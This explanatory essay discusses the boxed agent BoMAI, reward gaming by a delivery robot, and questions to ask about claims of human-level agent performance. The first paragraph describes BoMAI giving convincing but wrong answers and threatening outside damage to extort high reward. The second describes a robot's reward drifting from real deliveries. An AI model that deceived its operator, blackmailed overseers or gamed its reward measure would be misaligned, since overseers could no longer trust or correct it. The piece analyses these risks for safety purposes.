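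The room doesn't protect the reward from what happens inside it. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, and these are correct only if the operator can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues consider this deception safe enough to fix by trial and error, for example by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its last proposal. They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, but the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

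An agent that can only exchange text in a sealed room can't deliver parcels. For most jobs, evaluators need a second measure of success that the agent can't influence and didn't train on. For example, the delivery company could phone a random sample of customers. If the robot's scanner shows 99% of parcels arriving on time but only 60% of customers say theirs did, the robot's expected reward no longer measures deliveries.

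### Questions to ask about a claim of human-level performance

Before relying on a claim that an agent performs at least as well as a human in expectation, a reader can ask:

- Which human is the reference, what could that person observe, and when did anyone measure their performance?
- Does the expectation use the true environment, the agent's beliefs or somebody else's?
- Does the comparison start before the agent's first action, or from a situation that the agent has already created?
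- After how many steps does the guarantee hold, with what probability, and how often may the agent ask for help until then?
- Whose preferences does the reward represent, and do they accept the trade-offs that a single number implies?
- How do the agent and the human compare in their worst runs, and do losses add up or multiply?
- What happens to the guarantee if none of the agent's world-models is correct, and has anyone compared its predictions with results?
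- Would the human still perform as well after a year of relying on the agent?
- Can the agent influence the reward, and does an independent measure of the task give the same ranking?
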